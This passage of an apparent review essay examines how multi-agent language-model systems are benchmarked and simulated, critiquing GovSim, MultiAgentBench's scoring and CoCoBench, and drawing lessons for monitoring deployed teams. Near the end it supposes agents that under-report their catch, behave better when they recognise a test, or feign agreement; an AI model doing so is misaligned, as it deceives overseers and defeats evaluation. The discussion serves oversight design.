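A simulation isn't realistic just because its agents make mistakes, however. In Park and colleagues' simulated town, a student ate lunch three times in a row, a mistake that people rarely make. For GovSim, Piatti and colleagues tested each model separately on the skills that the game requires, such as working out how much a group can safely take, and the models that did better also kept the resource alive for longer. A weak model may therefore overfish because it gets the arithmetic wrong, whereas a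 human community that understands the arithmetic can still overfish because each member is tempted to take more. The collapse looks the same in both cases, but a remedy for poor arithmetic, such as a calculator, would not help the human community.

Current simulations may also leave out the friction of human groups. In *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of three, five, seven or nine people with similar or varied expertise. The groups generated ideas, chose between options, negotiated or carried out a plan. Combining these conditions with three simulation frameworks gave 96 settings, each with up to ten scenarios. GPT-4.1 produced the conversations, and another model classified every utterance using psychologist Robert Bales's 1950 scheme for studying small groups.

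Suggestions, information, opinions and agreement dominated in all three frameworks. Disagreement, tension and antagonism were rare and increased little even when the task was to negotiate or resolve a conflict. The type of goal had the clearest effect, but mainly on how the groups organised their work. Groups carrying out a plan, for example, paid more attention to time and technical coordination. Varying the members' expertise had no significant effect.

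In the Scripted framework, groups reached consensus more often as they grew, but the other two frameworks, Sotopia and TinyTroupe, showed no steady rise. Vijjini and colleagues attribute the rise in Scripted to its single central process, which generates the whole conversation and can write agreement for nine people as easily as for three. Someone designing a team might welcome such ready agreement among nine agents, but it should make someone simulating a committee suspicious.

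The study didn't include any human groups. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the simulators "underrepresent" disagreement, which is plausible, but polite strangers planning a community fair might not disagree much either. They also checked the classifier on only 50 utterances spread over all the categories. About 84% of the labels were correct, but the sample is too small to show whether the classifier often mistook mild disagreement for an opinion. The results are good evidence that these simulators respond weakly to a change that ought to produce conflict. Measuring how much conflict is missing would require a comparison with human groups.

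### Benchmarks that mix kinds

Some benchmarks apply the same scores to several kinds of system. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in six scenarios. The agents share a goal in four of them, which involve writing research proposals, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database faults and writing software. Their goals conflict in the other two, bargaining and the party game Werewolf, which Zhu and colleagues describe as social simulations. Every scenario has a task score and a coordination score, for which a language model rates how well the agents planned and communicated.

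Coordination scores and task scores often diverge. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of the five models tested, 75.0, and the lowest task score, 0.21%. GPT-4o mini had a coordination score of 61.5 and a task score of 33.6%. The model with the best task score also had the best coordination score in only two of the six scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf, and in none of the four with a shared goal, where coordination should help most. These results are a clear reason not to choose a team by its coordination score, although they cover only five models, which are now old.

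A further measure tracks progress through milestones. A language model notes which agents contributed to each one, and the team's score is the average share of milestones that an agent contributed to:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

Here N is the number of agents, M the number of milestones, and nⱼ the number of milestones to which agent j contributed. Suppose five agents reach all ten milestones. If they divide the work so that each milestone has one contributor, they score 10/50 = 0.2. If all five work on every milestone, they score 1. A single agent that reaches all ten also scores 1. A team therefore scores lower for dividing the work, which is often the reason for using a team.

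This affects what Zhu and colleagues can conclude about team size. They found that the milestone score fell as the number of agents rose from one to seven, and they attribute the fall to the growing complexity of collaboration. Some of the fall would occur even if collaboration added no difficulty, because more agents would be sharing the same milestones. They also found a significant improvement in coordination between one agent and three. But a single agent has no other agent to communicate with, and the benchmark gives a communication score of zero when there is no communication.

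The meaning of a coordination score is also unclear in Werewolf, because a werewolf who misleads the village communicates well for its own side while damaging the other side's coordination. Zhu and colleagues describe a game in which two villagers with special powers, the Seer and the Witch, were too cautious about sharing what they knew, and the village lost. They call this both a missed opportunity and an example of emergent social behaviour. Both readings are possible, but they need different evidence. One lost game is enough to show a designer that the villagers can fail in this way, but a claim about how trust develops in groups would need many games and some check that the prompts hadn't encouraged secrecy.

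Coordination may also be too varied for a single number. *CoCoBench* (2026) separately scores how well agents assign tasks, order steps, avoid using the same resource at once and hand work over. In 897 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the correlations between these scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.16, so a run that scored well on one skill was hardly more likely to score well on another. This may be partly because a run designed to test handovers contains little evidence about the other skills. Even so, averaging the scores could hide a weakness that a designer needs to find.

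Measuring the process is still useful because a higher task score alone doesn't show that coordination helped. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) recommends also reporting how much time parallel work saves and how good the collaboration was, for instance how redundant the messages were. These measures help researchers explain a gain, but someone who just needs a working program should still prefer the team that writes better code, even if its messages are repetitive.

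*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) scores threads from Moltbook, the social network for agents, as collaborations. A thread qualifies if at least three agents wrote at least five comments over at least 30 minutes and used a technical keyword. The benchmark compares its quality with that of similar threads in which only one agent posted, which is a sensible attempt at a single-agent baseline. But nobody gave these agents a shared goal, and three agents complaining about the same programming language could meet all the criteria. Such a thread would probably score low because the quality score gives extra weight to working code. The low score would show only that the agents weren't writing software, which they may never have set out to do.

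### What the results say about deployed agents

A company that uses debating agents will mostly ask questions for which it has no answer key. It can test an aggregated debate to learn how often the final vote is right on similar questions, but the test won't show whether a particular unanimous answer is right, since agents can agree on a mistake. Results from adversarial debate apply to a judge and debaters like those in the test, and don't show that the debaters will be honest when there is no opponent to contradict them.

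Simulations can be more informative about deployed agents than about people. If a company plans to let five copies of a model share a limited computing budget, a GovSim run with that model is fairly direct evidence of what the copies might do, whether or not fishers would do the same. The standard for prompts also changes, because the test should copy the deployed prompt as exactly as possible. It should include a line telling agents to be considerate if the deployed prompt has one, and it should keep the same layout, because even the format of a persona can affect how often agents cooperate.

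Unawareness still seems important here, even though the PIMMUR requirements don't formally apply to such a test. Agents that recognise they are being tested on overuse of a shared resource may behave better than they would at work, where the same problem looks like an ordinary series of jobs.

A collaboration score transfers best when the deployed team has the same models, harness and tools and does the same kind of work. But it covers only what the grader checks. Suppose the fishing team gets a perfect score by bringing in all 650 tonnes, although one agent under-reports its catch each month and another quietly takes less to make up for it. If the second agent is replaced by one that doesn't compensate, the team could empty the lake within months.

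AgentVerse showed that unplanned behaviour occurs even in teams that researchers built only to do a job. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that even tightly scripted systems regularly do things that nobody designed. They also describe an experiment, modelled on the Stanford prison study, in which agents played guards and prisoners. The agents' assigned personalities affected how persuasive they were and whether abusive behaviour emerged. A role that improves a team's work might therefore also change how its members treat one another. These examples don't establish how often such behaviour would occur in an ordinary business.

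Benchmarks are usually too small to catch rare problems. Suppose a team does something destructive in one of every 200 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance that a benchmark of 100 tasks contains no such case is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

So the team would more likely than not pass without an incident. The company should still expect about 50 incidents over 10,000 tasks in use. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't solve this, because some problems arise only when the agents respond to each other.

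Someone therefore has to watch the group as well as its output. The agents' actions are likely to be more useful to monitor than their words, since agents can express agreement without changing their position. In the fishing team, a monitor could compare each reported catch with the fall in the stock. It shouldn't block every unexpected action, because some, such as volunteering to help another agent, are helpful. Before deployment, the designers can also look for problems by running the finished team as a simulation, for example with a smaller lake or a member that stops responding. They can record what the agents do to one another even in runs where the team still brings in the fish.
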